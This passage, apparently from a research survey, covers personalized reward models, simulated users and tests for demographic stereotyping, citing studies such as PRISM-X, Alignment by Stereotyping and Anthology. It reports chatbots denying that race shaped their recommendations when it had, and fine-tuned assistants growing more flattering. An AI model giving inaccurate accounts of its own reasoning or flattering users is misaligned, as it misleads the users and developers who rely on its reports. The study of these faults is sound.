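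Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found a case of this outside personalization. They ranked real answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit by their votes relative to other answers to the same question, and had language models write answers aimed at each level of popularity. A predictor trained on the synthetic answers had a correlation of 0.947 with the intended popularity of other synthetic answers, but −0.073 with the popularity of real ones. A predictor trained on real answers had a correlation of 0.759 with the intended popularity of synthetic ones. The models had made "popular" answers more explicitly reasoned, while real readers responded more to feeling and expression. The synthetic labels came from the instructions given to the models, not from simulated users' choices, but the lesson for testing is the same.

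Even a good test of choices between fixed answers may not predict how an assistant will behave after training. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the Bradley–Terry model that encouraged the notes scored 78.7 percent on the benchmark, against 80.6 percent for the critique-writing model of the same size. *Personalized RewardBench* ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the answers they selected from 16 drafts, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.09 for two earlier personalized benchmarks and 0.26 for the new one. With only six models, all of these correlations could be due to chance, so none of the benchmarks is a safe substitute for checking the selected answers.

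### Who loses in existing comparisons

Exaggeration makes uncommon preferences rarer in the training data. In the running example, women who prefer the plain answer are 40 percent of real churchgoers but account for 10 percent of the simulated labels. Studies of personalized reward models show what tends to happen to users with rare preferences, although most of these studies use artificial users.

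In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy for users with common and rare preferences on two datasets. Personal-LLM uses existing reward models and mixtures of them as users, while DSP contains several preference styles. Of the methods in the table, VPL infers a hidden user type from past choices, GPO learns to generalize from a few examples, and P-RLHF learns a user vector. Their own method, PAFO, trains a specialist model for each preference group and then trains a single model to imitate the specialists.

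| Method | Personal-LLM, rare | Personal-LLM, common | DSP, rare | DSP, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| VPL | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| GPO | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

An accuracy of 31 or 34 percent is worse than guessing, which means that the model usually predicts the majority's preference for people who hold the opposite one. On Personal-LLM, two of the personalized methods did worse for users with rare preferences than no personalization. Giving rare preferences more weight in training raised accuracy on them to 73 percent on both datasets. This remedy requires real dissent in the data, because if simulated churchgoers disagree with their group only by chance, extra weight on those labels amplifies noise.

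Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier comparison of eight methods. One of the eight artificial users in their version of Personal-LLM agreed with the majority vote on only 33 percent of pairs. For this user, a reward model trained on everyone's choices failed, a separate model trained only on the user's own choices worked, and a shared model with user vectors worked only partly. Most real people supply a few dozen labels at most, which is too few to train a separate model.

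The same comparison shows why exaggerated users can make personalization look more valuable than it is. In P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset whose users have opposite tastes by design, at least one user disagreed with the others on every pair. Five real annotators of Reddit summaries disagreed on 49 percent of pairs. Personalization improved accuracy most on P-SOUPS, while nearly all methods performed about equally on the real annotators. A simulator that raises k adds disagreement of this kind, and a personalized model will then seem to succeed because it predicts the added disagreement.

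Personalization also made a reward model worse at judging shared quality when the users were synthetic. Dong and colleagues further trained an existing reward model on single users from the two synthetic datasets, and its scores on a standard test of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 percent. Its scores stayed largely stable when it was trained on the real annotators. The stronger personal preferences in the synthetic data may have overridden what the model had learned about shared quality, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

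*P-GenRM* shows that a method need not neglect small groups. It sorted PRISM participants by similar preferences into a few large clusters and many small ones. Its accuracy was 65.3 percent over all test cases and 65.2 percent when every cluster counted equally. The labels came from real people, so this result is more relevant than results for artificial users. But the method formed the clusters from its own analysis of preferences, so the result does not rule out errors for people whose preferences differ from those of their religious or ethnic group.

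### What PRISM-X tested

The best evidence from real users comes from PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues had returning PRISM participants compare four assistants blind. The participants came from 52 countries and had given their original ratings two years earlier. The first, the base assistant, was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model trained on all PRISM participants' preferences together, and the third also had a learned vector for each participant. The fourth received a written profile in its prompt. For some participants the profile contained only demographics, and for others it also summarized their past preferences.

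The participants held four conversations with each assistant: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional well-being. They chose the best first response, then continued each conversation, ranked the assistants and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| Personal vector | 31.8% | +5.8 |
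| Pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The personal vectors added about 1.5 points to the gain from pooled preferences, a small but statistically significant difference. Written profiles made the assistant less popular than it was without personalization. They also led to shorter answers, which explained much of the drop. The researchers did not try to optimize the prompts.

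GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographics, stated values and description of a good assistant. In the easier version, it read the real person's four conversations and ranked them. In the harder version, it held its own conversations before ranking. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for the same order.

| Who ranked the assistants | Average τ with the person's ranking | Same favorite |
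|---|---|---|
| The same person, by ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulated user, real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |

The reported odds imply that people ranked the assistant with personal vectors first about a third of the time. Always naming that assistant would therefore have matched a person's favorite about as often as the simulated users did in the harder version. Over the whole sample, though, the simulated preferences for the four assistants correlated with the real ones at 0.98 to 0.99. Of the three parts, the simulation recovered s well and u poorly.

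The simulated users also repeated their demographic details and stated preferences more than real participants did, averaging 3.6 versus 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. This is consistent with a simulator that gives profile facts too much weight, but the scores measure only what the simulated users wrote and don't show how they made choices.

PRISM-X does not isolate the effect of exaggerated labels, because all the training used real people's ratings and the simulated users only evaluated the finished assistants. Its accuracy figures cover individuals and the whole sample, not the gaps between groups. The experiment does confirm with real users that training amplifies the traits that preference labels reward. Both fine-tuned assistants became more flattering and more eager to act as a friend, by 0.5 and 0.6 points on ten-point scales, and participants gave higher ratings to answers with these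 traits.

### The experiment that would decide

None of these studies trains a personalized reward model on simulated labels and then evaluates it within real demographic groups. Singh and colleagues come closest with a model that was trained on synthetic preferences and satisfied real users, but its task was recommendation and they did not report results by group.

A decisive experiment would begin with real people who have judged pairs of answers and whose demographics are known. PRISM could supply the training data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which compares personalized reward models, found 1,287 participants there with at least six conversations each, and set half of them aside as new users. The researchers would train the same reward model on four sets of labels for the same people and answer pairs:

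- **Real labels** from the participants themselves.
- **Simulated labels** from a language model that has each participant's profile.
- **Simulated labels with corrected gaps**, in which the researchers change just enough labels for each group's share to match the human one.
- **Simulated labels with random changes**, in which they change equally many labels but leave each group's share as it was.

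Comparing the third and fourth models would show the effect of the exaggerated gap, because both would contain the same amount of added noise. Comparing the first and third would show the errors that remain when the group shares are right, mainly the missing individual part.

PRISM participants rarely judged the same answers, so the correct shares and the test scores both need new data. The audit described earlier, in which 200 people in each of two groups judge the same 40 pairs, would be a reasonable minimum for the test. The shares for the correction should come from a separate sample of people judging pairs like those in the training data.

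The researchers should report accuracy separately for people who usually agree with their group's majority and people who usually do not. They would have to sort people using half of the pairs and score the models on the other half, because otherwise a model that predicts the majority's choice would be wrong about the dissenters by definition. The same people should rate the answers that each model selects from 16 drafts, since exaggeration has a larger effect when a model selects from more drafts.

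If the reasoning in the running example is right, the model trained on uncorrected labels will do slightly better than the corrected model for typical members of each group and much worse for dissenters, and the difference will be larger in the selected answers than in the accuracy scores. If the two models serve dissenters equally well, exaggerated gaps matter less than the missing individual differences, and developers should focus on better profiles.

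## Testing whether an assistant has learned the group instead of the person

If an assistant keeps giving religious advice to Diane, a churchgoer, it may have learned that she likes such advice, or only that churchgoers do. Its answers look the same in both cases as long as her preferences match her group's, so a developer needs tests that distinguish the two cases. The difference matters because group membership usually reveals little about what an individual prefers.

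### How much a group label adds

The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, examined it using data from 5,002 Americans, who had each judged whether about 22 online comments were toxic. Their baseline model had a separate output layer for each person, trained on that person's judgments. Another version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A control version had the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random.

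The real groups never did significantly better than the baseline or the random groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, accuracy rose from 59.4 to 60.4 on a 100-point scale with the group layers, but it reached 60.5 with random groups. Without the random groups for comparison, a developer might have credited age with the gain. The experiment used a small language model and tested one attribute at a time. Combinations of attributes might help more, and comments that attack a particular group might divide people more clearly than toxic comments in general.

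In that study, the model already had evidence about each individual. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), by the three researchers who earlier measured exaggeration in survey answers, tested demographics without such evidence. It predicted how 1,309 PRISM participants, each with at least four conversations, ranked chatbot answers. A model given no information about the participant put 65.8 percent of answer pairs in the right order. Adding demographics and experience with chatbots lowered this by 0.55 percentage points, probably because the model learned chance patterns along with real ones. The most useful personal information added 0.13 points, while a better model of what everyone likes added 1.11.

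The participants did have different tastes. For example, the weight they gave to an answer's length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. But demographics did not capture these differences well enough to improve the predictions.

PRISM participants also described in their own words how an assistant should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these 1,500 descriptions by the values they mention. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent and every other value in less than a quarter. A friendly, supportive manner came up in 23 percent. Even if one group asked for it twice as often as everyone else, most of that group would not have asked for it. The descriptions averaged only 40 words, so someone who did not mention friendliness may still like it. But people openly disagreed about how human an assistant should seem. Of those who mentioned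 this, 57 percent wanted it to seem human and 33 percent did not.

### What a correct group average is worth

When a developer knows only a user's group, the group average is the best available guess. Orlikowski and colleagues accept this, noting that group attributes can serve as base rates. But the guess has to match how much the group actually differs from others.

For the Texan women discussed earlier, the table compares three forecasts of the share who prefer the answer that mentions a pastor, assuming equal numbers in each group. Lower log loss is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.693.

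| Forecast | Churchgoers | Others | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the group | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.692 |
| Uses the correct shares | 60% | 45% | 0.681 |
| Uses exaggerated shares | 95% | 20% | 1.038 |

Knowing the group improves the forecast by 0.011. Exaggerating the difference worsens it by 0.346, about 30 times as much. Knowing the group helps more on questions that divide people more sharply, such as some political ones, but whenever the true difference is modest, exaggerating it harms the forecast far more than knowing the group improves it.

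Using group averages can be reasonable, but an assistant is at fault if it gives them more weight than real differences between groups justify, or if it keeps relying on them after the user's own choices suggest different preferences. Few tests detect both faults, so a developer should combine several.

### Swap the identity cue

The most direct test is to change only the identity cue, so that any change in the prediction comes from that cue. For example, the developer gives a personalized reward model Diane's past choices and her profile, records its prediction, then replaces "churchgoing" with "not religious" in the profile and runs the model again.

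Some change is reasonable because the two groups do differ. The assistant fails if the change is too large or shrinks too slowly as evidence about Diane accumulates. As in the earlier example, each past choice has a 70 percent chance of matching a woman's taste. The table shows how much the swap should change the estimated probability that Diane likes religious framing.

| Plain answers chosen so far | Change with correct shares | Change with exaggerated shares |
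|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | 75 points |
| 2 | 9 points | 73 points |
| 5 | 1 point | 21 points |

After five plain choices, an accurate model has almost stopped using her church attendance, while the exaggerated one still relies on it heavily. A developer should therefore run the swap with histories of different lengths, because testing only new users would miss a model that starts with the correct shares but gives too little weight to what people choose.

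The past choices must not reveal the cue. If Diane once picked an answer about choosing a hymn, the model can still infer after the swap that she goes to church. How the cue is presented also matters, since the cue-format experiments found different effects for names, explicit statements and past conversations.

The developer should also run the test in reverse, by keeping the identity cue and changing the evidence about the individual. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with stated preferences in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They reversed the preference in profiles of people who favored one option over another, then asked the same question again. The answer switched to the opposite side in 94.8 percent of cases. This was a fault in their study, because the questions called for a neutral answer, but it shows that models can respond strongly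 to a preference in a profile. If a personalized reward model reacts to "churchgoing" but hardly at all to reversed choices, it has learned the group instead of the person.

### Score people within their group

Overall accuracy can look good even if a model uses nothing about individuals beyond their group. One way to score a model is to pair a woman who preferred the pastor answer with one who did not and check whether the model gave the first a higher probability of preferring it, counting ties as half. A model that uses only the correct group shares scores 58 percent across all the Texan women. Such a model scores 88 percent if the test uses simulated women from groups with shares of 95 and 20 percent.

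Restricting the comparison to two churchgoers lowers both scores to 50 percent, because the model gives every churchgoer the same probability. Only information about the individual can raise this within-group score. The groups also need to be large enough to give a stable score. Orlikowski and colleagues had only 23 nonbinary participants, and accuracy for that group had a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points across runs.

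A within-group average can still hide errors about people who differ from their group, so predictions for those people need a separate score. The developer can compare that score with and without the profile. If the profile makes predictions better for typical churchgoers and worse for atypical ones, the model is relying on the group. Even if the model has the correct share of churchgoers who hold each preference, the profile will unavoidably make predictions somewhat less accurate for a new user who is atypical, but this loss should mostly disappear after the user has made several choices.

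Finding people who go against their group takes more data than most collections have. A churchgoer who picks a plain answer once may have just liked its tone. When Chen and colleagues estimated people's tastes separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Participants had a median of six conversations each. Those estimates concerned features such as length and formatting, and a strong religious preference might be easier to detect. Still, a developer should check that people who go against their group in one half of the data also tend to do so in the other.

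### Shuffle the groups

Randomly reassigning people to groups shows how a model would score if the groups meant nothing. Orlikowski and colleagues did this before training, to rule out the extra layers as the source of any gains. Researchers can also shuffle the labels after the model has answered, which takes much less compute and can be repeated thousands of times. If the real groups produce a larger effect than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model's answers depend on group membership.

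An accurate model's answers would also follow real group differences, so that result does not show a fault. A more informative version of the test shuffles the individual evidence within each group. Each churchgoer keeps her profile but receives another churchgoer's past choices. If the model still predicts just as well, it was not using those choices to tell churchgoers apart.

### The homogenization rate

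*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combined a shuffling test with a measure of how far simulated people move toward the center of their group. The study used 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 of the survey's questions. Seven models answered with no information about the user, with a demographic profile, or after a conversation that revealed the same demographic facts.

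For each group, the researchers calculated a center, c, made up of the median human answer to each question. They then compared a person's own answers, h, with the model's answers for that person, m:

homogenization rate = share of people for whom distance(m, c) < distance(h, c)

Suppose there are two questions, the group center is (4, 4), a real person answered (6, 3), and the model answered (5, 4). The person is 2.2 points from the center and the model is 1 point away, so this person counts as pulled toward the group. When another group member's answers replace the model's, about 50 percent of people count as pulled toward the group, which serves as the human baseline.

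The researchers also measured alignment, the average correlation between a person's 55 answers and the model's. The last two columns show the group gap and within-group spread ratios defined earlier. A ratio of 1 matches real people.

| Model | Alignment, no profile | Alignment, profile | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue | Gap ratio, profile | Spread ratio, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
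| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55% | 44% | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69% | 47% | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 67% | 52% | 1.77 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 80% | 40% | 1.40 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83% | 72% | 1.46 | 0.57 |

Profiles improved alignment for five models, and those models' judgments moved toward the person's group for between 55 and 83 percent of people. In all five, this rate was significantly higher than with shuffled groups for each of the six attributes tested, including age, education and occupation. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gained average alignment by losing individuality.

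### What the rate does and does not detect

An ideal predictor would do badly on this measure, because it depends on whether a model gives a best guess or a random draw. If a model knows exactly how people with each profile answer but nothing else about the person, its best guess is close to the group center. Most real people are farther from the center, so its homogenization rate would be close to 100 percent. Random draws from the answers of people with the same profile would have a rate of about 50 percent, the same as the human baseline, but about twice the expected squared error of the best guess.

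A high homogenization rate therefore shows that individuality is missing, which is unavoidable when a model makes a best guess from a profile alone. It does not show that the model exaggerates differences between groups. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest rates, but its groups were almost exactly as far apart as real ones. QwQ-32B had a lower rate but separated the groups by 1.77 times the real distance. A developer who chose the model with the lower rate would get the one that exaggerates group differences more.

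A low rate can also be misleading, because a model can stay away from a group's center simply by being wrong about the group. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate and also the lowest alignment with a profile. Its answers for members of the same group were much more alike than those of real members, so its low rate does not show realistic variety.

This problem complicates the most encouraging result. When dialogue replaced the profile, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81 to 32 percent, but its alignment also fell, from 0.61 to 0.54 after career conversations and 0.57 after investment conversations. Both are lower than the 0.58 it reached with no information about the user. GPT-5 had written the conversations from the same demographic profiles and invented any further detail about the person, so the lower rate cannot be the result of GPT-5.1 having more information about the real respondents.

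The instructions also changed, describing the model as a chatbot that tailors its answers when it had a profile, but telling it to adopt the user's perspective when it had dialogue. In the career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 85 percent after one turn to 81 percent after three and 24 percent after all five, while Qwen2.5-72B's rate stayed above 70 percent throughout. Even with dialogue, all seven models' answers remained closer to the group center than real people's on a separate measure of average distance.

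Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real PRISM conversations, which removes the problem of invented dialogue. Three of four models gave answers significantly farther from the group center when they received a real conversation instead of a profile. However, the comparison measured only distance from the group, not whether the answers came closer to the participants' own values.

A better measure would test whether the model correctly predicts how a person differs from the group. If m is the model's answer, h is the person's answer, and c is the average answer of people with the same profile, the developer can correlate m − c with h − c. A model that has information only about the profile should score about zero, whether it gives its best guess or draws an answer at random, because only correct information about the individual would raise the score.

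### Recommendations after a user reveals a race

The tests so far concern predicted answers, but Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, applied a version of the cue swap to recommendations. They sent seven chatbots about 120,000 generated requests for universities or neighborhoods, with varying test scores, budgets and other constraints. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned things associated with a racial group, some used dialect, and some gave no hint of race. They then looked up what share of the students or residents at each recommended place were of the user's race.

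Stating a race had the largest effect, references associated with a race had a smaller one, and dialect had little or none. The explicit requests included phrases like "keep in mind, I am Black", which can reasonably be read as asking the chatbot to consider race. A passing reference to a volunteer organization is much weaker evidence that the user wants this.

The researchers also asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations. When a Black user gave no hint of their race, the neighborhoods GPT-4o recommended were on average 12.5 percent Black. The average was 15.9 percent when the user hinted at or stated their race and GPT-4o denied that it mattered, and 35.6 percent when GPT-4o acknowledged an influence. Some differences in other models were negligible, but the denials were unreliable, so a developer should compare the recommendations rather than ask the model to explain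 them.

White users received much the same suggestions whether or not they revealed their race. Removing the racial cue therefore in effect gave everyone the recommendations for white users rather than neutral ones.

These results show that the cue changed the recommendations, but not whether it changed them too much. Some Black students want to attend a historically Black university, and the study did not measure how many. To detect exaggeration, researchers would need to compare the recommendations with the preferences of real students who have similar grades and budgets.

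### Groups inferred from a conversation

A model can still guess demographic facts that have been deleted from a profile. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations in which users asked about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some users mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to identify which group the model had assigned to the user.

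When users had not stated a race, the probe for Gemma 2 9B indicated "Asian" in 98.8 percent of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4 percent of conversations with neutral ones. But when asked directly about the user's group, each of the three models tested named the stereotyped group in less than 2 percent of cases.

In a harder test, users stated one group and then talked about things associated with another. For white and nonbinary users, the probe for Gemma indicated the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. When Gemma answered questions where gender was relevant, it mentioned the wrong gender in 8 to 26 percent more of its answers. Testing such conflicts is a useful addition to the cue swap, because changing only the stated group may leave a stronger cue in place.

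Neplenbroek and colleagues also shifted the models' activations toward the group the user had stated, which largely corrected the error. Shifting them toward "no information" for users who had not stated a group did not work, and some answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

Real conversations contain far fewer stereotypes than these. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to more than 34,000 real users' conversations. Even the frontier model Kimi K2.6 was poor at inferring users' attributes from the PRISM conversations. For all but two of the seven attributes (gender and English proficiency), it did no better than always guessing the largest group.

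Group differences in the advice were correspondingly small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations after individual conversations differed by up to $20,000, but this exaggerates the contrast because individual extremes always lie farther apart than group averages. For a fairer comparison, the next table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma 3 12B recommended to two users.

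| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Belonging to different groups added at most $25, while discussing different topics added at least $173. For instance, models recommended lower salaries after conversations about finding a job. Younger users discuss job searches more often, so they receive slightly lower recommendations even if the model never infers their age.

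Topics explained only part of the group differences, however. Including them in the analysis reduced the estimated influence of demographics by about 15 percent. It is therefore useful for developers to compare users who discussed the same topic, as well as groups overall. If the difference disappears within a topic, removing demographic facts from the profile will not fix it. PERSONA pairs profiles and questions at random, which prevents this problem in training data, but real users choose their own topics.

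### Options a user never receives

Stereotyping can also affect what an assistant leaves out. If Diane receives only suggestions that involve prayer or her pastor, she cannot tell that someone else received a template for a firm letter. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues asked 13 models 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 profiles. They pooled the options the models suggested for each question, about 20 on average, and identified which ones would be useful to each person. They then measured how many of those each answer contained.

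Without a profile, the models included 71 to 87 percent of the useful options. With a profile, they included 34 to 53 percent. GPT-5.4 had the largest fall, from 87 to 34 percent. The omissions also varied with gender, age and physical health. A simple measure for one option is

omission gap = share of group members who do not receive it − share of other people who do not receive it

where both shares count only people for whom the option would be useful. If an assistant leaves out the firm letter for 70 percent of such churchgoers and 40 percent of such nonchurchgoers, the gap is 30 points.

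Wang and colleagues treat a large gap as evidence that the attribute caused the omission, but the profiles also contained occupations, emotions and personal preferences, which may differ between groups. Changing only the attribute in each profile would isolate its effect. Personalization is also partly meant to shorten the list. A language model made the initial judgments of usefulness, and human reviewers agreed with them about 84 percent of the time, but the reviewers were judging on behalf of the people in the profiles. Real users might be glad to receive fewer suggestions, or might miss different ones.

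The omissions were hard to correct with a prompt. When the models received both a profile and earlier conversations, Wang and colleagues told them to first consider whether this information was needed. This raised the share of useful options that GPT-5.4-mini included from 39 to 45 percent, compared with 87 percent when it had no information about the user. A developer can instead generate some candidate answers without the profile and use the personalized reward model to select from all the candidates. This restores the missing options to the candidates, but they will reach Diane only if the reward model does not exaggerate her group's preferences.

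## Giving the simulated user individual detail

A labeling model given only the information that Diane is a churchgoing woman from Texas can do little except infer her preferences from her group. Adding more detail about her helps most when the detail comes from a real person and is relevant to the choice. Detail that a model invents can introduce more stereotypes.

### When detail weakens stereotyping in people

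Social psychologists have studied the same remedy in human judgment. In *Sex Stereotypes and Social Judgment* (1980), Anne Locksley and colleagues had students judge how assertive a man or a woman was likely to be. Students who knew little besides the person's sex expected the man to be more assertive. Those who had read about one occasion when the person did or didn't stand up to someone based their judgment on that occasion, and the person's sex made no clear difference.

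Later work set limits on this result. Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg (1990) proposed that people start with a category and move on to individual attributes only if they have a reason to pay attention and the attributes fit the category badly. Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard (1996) argued instead that people process both at once, so a stereotype can change what a detail means. In an earlier experiment by Kunda and a colleague, participants judged a construction worker who hit an annoying person to be more aggressive than a housewife who did the same, presumably because they imagined different blows. The difference disappeared when the description made clear what had happened.

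Language models may not work the same way, but these limits are a useful guide to writing profiles. Diane's gardening is irrelevant to her quarrel with her brother. Saying that she "has thought hard about it" is relevant but ambiguous, because a model may assume that she prayed. Saying that she asked her pastor for advice and regretted it is relevant and hard to misread.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

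*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, is a large test of individual detail in simulated users. In 2024, an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It asked 99 scripted questions about their lives, work, health, money, religion and politics, and about 82 follow-up questions of its own. Participants spoke an average of 6,491 words. They then completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire and several economic games with real money, and repeated them two weeks later.

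Claude Opus 5.5 simulated every participant from different kinds of information. The demographic version used age, gender, race, political ideology and party. Another used a short paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger. The survey version used the participant's answers to other survey questions. To keep the model from looking up answers, the researchers dropped 27 survey questions that the interview also asked in nearly the same words, leaving 150.

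Normalized accuracy is a simulation's accuracy divided by how often the person gave the same answer two weeks later. The last column shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Accuracy gap by ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 | 7.9 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.76 | 10.3 |
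| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 6.9 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 4.5 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 5.2 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 5.2 |

Normalized accuracy makes all the simulations look good, because always giving the sample's most common answer, which was right 59.3 percent of the time, already scores about 0.75. Over that baseline, the five demographic facts added only about one percentage point, while the interview added ten.

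Using a better model did not make up for a lack of individual detail. In an earlier analysis, GPT-4o with interviews reached 65.6 percent, higher than Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics. Interviews outperformed demographics by roughly nine points in both models.

The self-written paragraphs did no better than demographics, even though they came from real people. They may have omitted party and ideology, which the demographic version included, and they seldom bear on a question about, say, gun permits. They also produced more stereotyped simulated users. Park and colleagues checked whether a simulation's answers agreed more with the person or with a prediction from demographics alone. The paragraph version agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points, while the version with interview and survey answers agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

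### Whether the interviews reduced exaggeration

Attitudes in the demographic simulations had an average correlation of 0.57 with political ideology, compared with 0.26 among the participants. Interview and survey answers together lowered the simulated correlation to 0.38 and raised the total spread of answers from 0.70 to 0.87 times the human spread. Multiplying the ratio of simulated to human correlation by the spread ratio gives a gap ratio for ideology, which falls from about 1.5 to 1.3. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over many questions, but it suggests that rich detail removes about half of the exaggeration.

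The accuracy gaps in the table show whether a simulation is more accurate for some groups than for others. The interview alone did not clearly reduce the ideological gap, but survey answers did, with or without the interview. Interview and survey answers together also reduced the gap between education levels from 6.9 to 2.7 points. The racial gap grew from 1.8 points with demographics to 3.6 with the interview, about the size of the difference in participants' own consistency. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points with interview and survey answers, so a developer who adds interviews to help people like Diane should check accuracy for churchgoers separately.

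Some of the improvement came from survey answers that were already in the transcripts in different words. In the interview, the average participant stated the answer to 10 percent of the survey questions and stated or implied the answer to 41 percent. For questions about political and moral attitudes, the stated or implied share was only about a quarter. Even on questions that the transcript did not clearly answer, the interview version was 5 points more accurate than the demographic one.

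Rich detail did not help predict choices in the economic games, such as how much of $5 to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for every participant gave an error of 0.28. People's answers to an interviewer may not show how they choose when money is at stake.

Nobody has tested these interviews on preference labels, which are also choices. The improvement could be much smaller than on survey questions. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, examples of a rater's earlier judgments raised agreement with that rater by only 1 to 3 points.

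### Life stories written by base models

Interviewing people is slow, so some researchers have language models write the life stories. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called Anthology, described in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They use base models because models trained as assistants wrote short, evasive life stories.

1. A base model continues the prompt "Tell me about yourself" about 10,000 times. One narrator, in their sixties, recalls growing up in the backwoods and sometimes going to school on an empty stomach.
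2. The model answers demographic questions as each narrator, several times over. This yields probabilities, such as a 90 percent chance that the narrator is a woman, since a story rarely states everything.
3. A program matches stories to the people in a real survey. The score of a match is the product of the probabilities for that person's traits. If a narrator is a woman with probability 0.9, aged 50 to 64 with probability 0.6 and a college graduate with probability 0.5, the score for a woman with those traits is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27.
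4. The program adds the real person's demographic facts to the matched story, and the model answers the survey.

Matching can be one-to-one or "greedy", which gives each person the best-matching story even if someone else already has it. Greedy matching usually worked better. *Anamnesis* (2026) packages the whole procedure in an open platform.

Moon and colleagues tested the method on six to eight questions from each of three Pew Research Center surveys. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale for the simulated and human distributions to match. The table shows results from greedy matching and, for prompts with only demographic facts, from the better of two formats.

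| Survey topic | Llama-3-70B, facts | Llama-3-70B, backstory | Mixtral-8x22B, facts | Mixtral-8x22B, backstory | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

In Mixtral, the backstories did worse than plain facts on two of the three surveys, although Moon and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. In Llama they helped every time, but closed only 4 to 14 percent of the distance to the human floor. Matching the backstories also matters, because when Llama was given randomly chosen ones on the food and medicine survey, the distance was 0.270, which was worse than with no backstory.

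### Longer stories and hostile partisans

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) lengthened the stories by having base models answer a series of interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained stray text such as computer code. It did not reject unusual people, which makes it safer than the plausibility checks in some labeling pipelines. In one test, this filter reduced the distance between simulated and human answers by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans. Stories based on more questions also came closer to human answers.

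The researchers then asked simulated partisans how moral, intelligent, hard-working and open-minded each party's members are. Real Democrats and Republicans differed by 1.63 points in their ratings of Democrats. The table gives the simulated difference as a multiple of the real one.

| Base model | Demographic questions and answers | Anthology backstory | Interview backstory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
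| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

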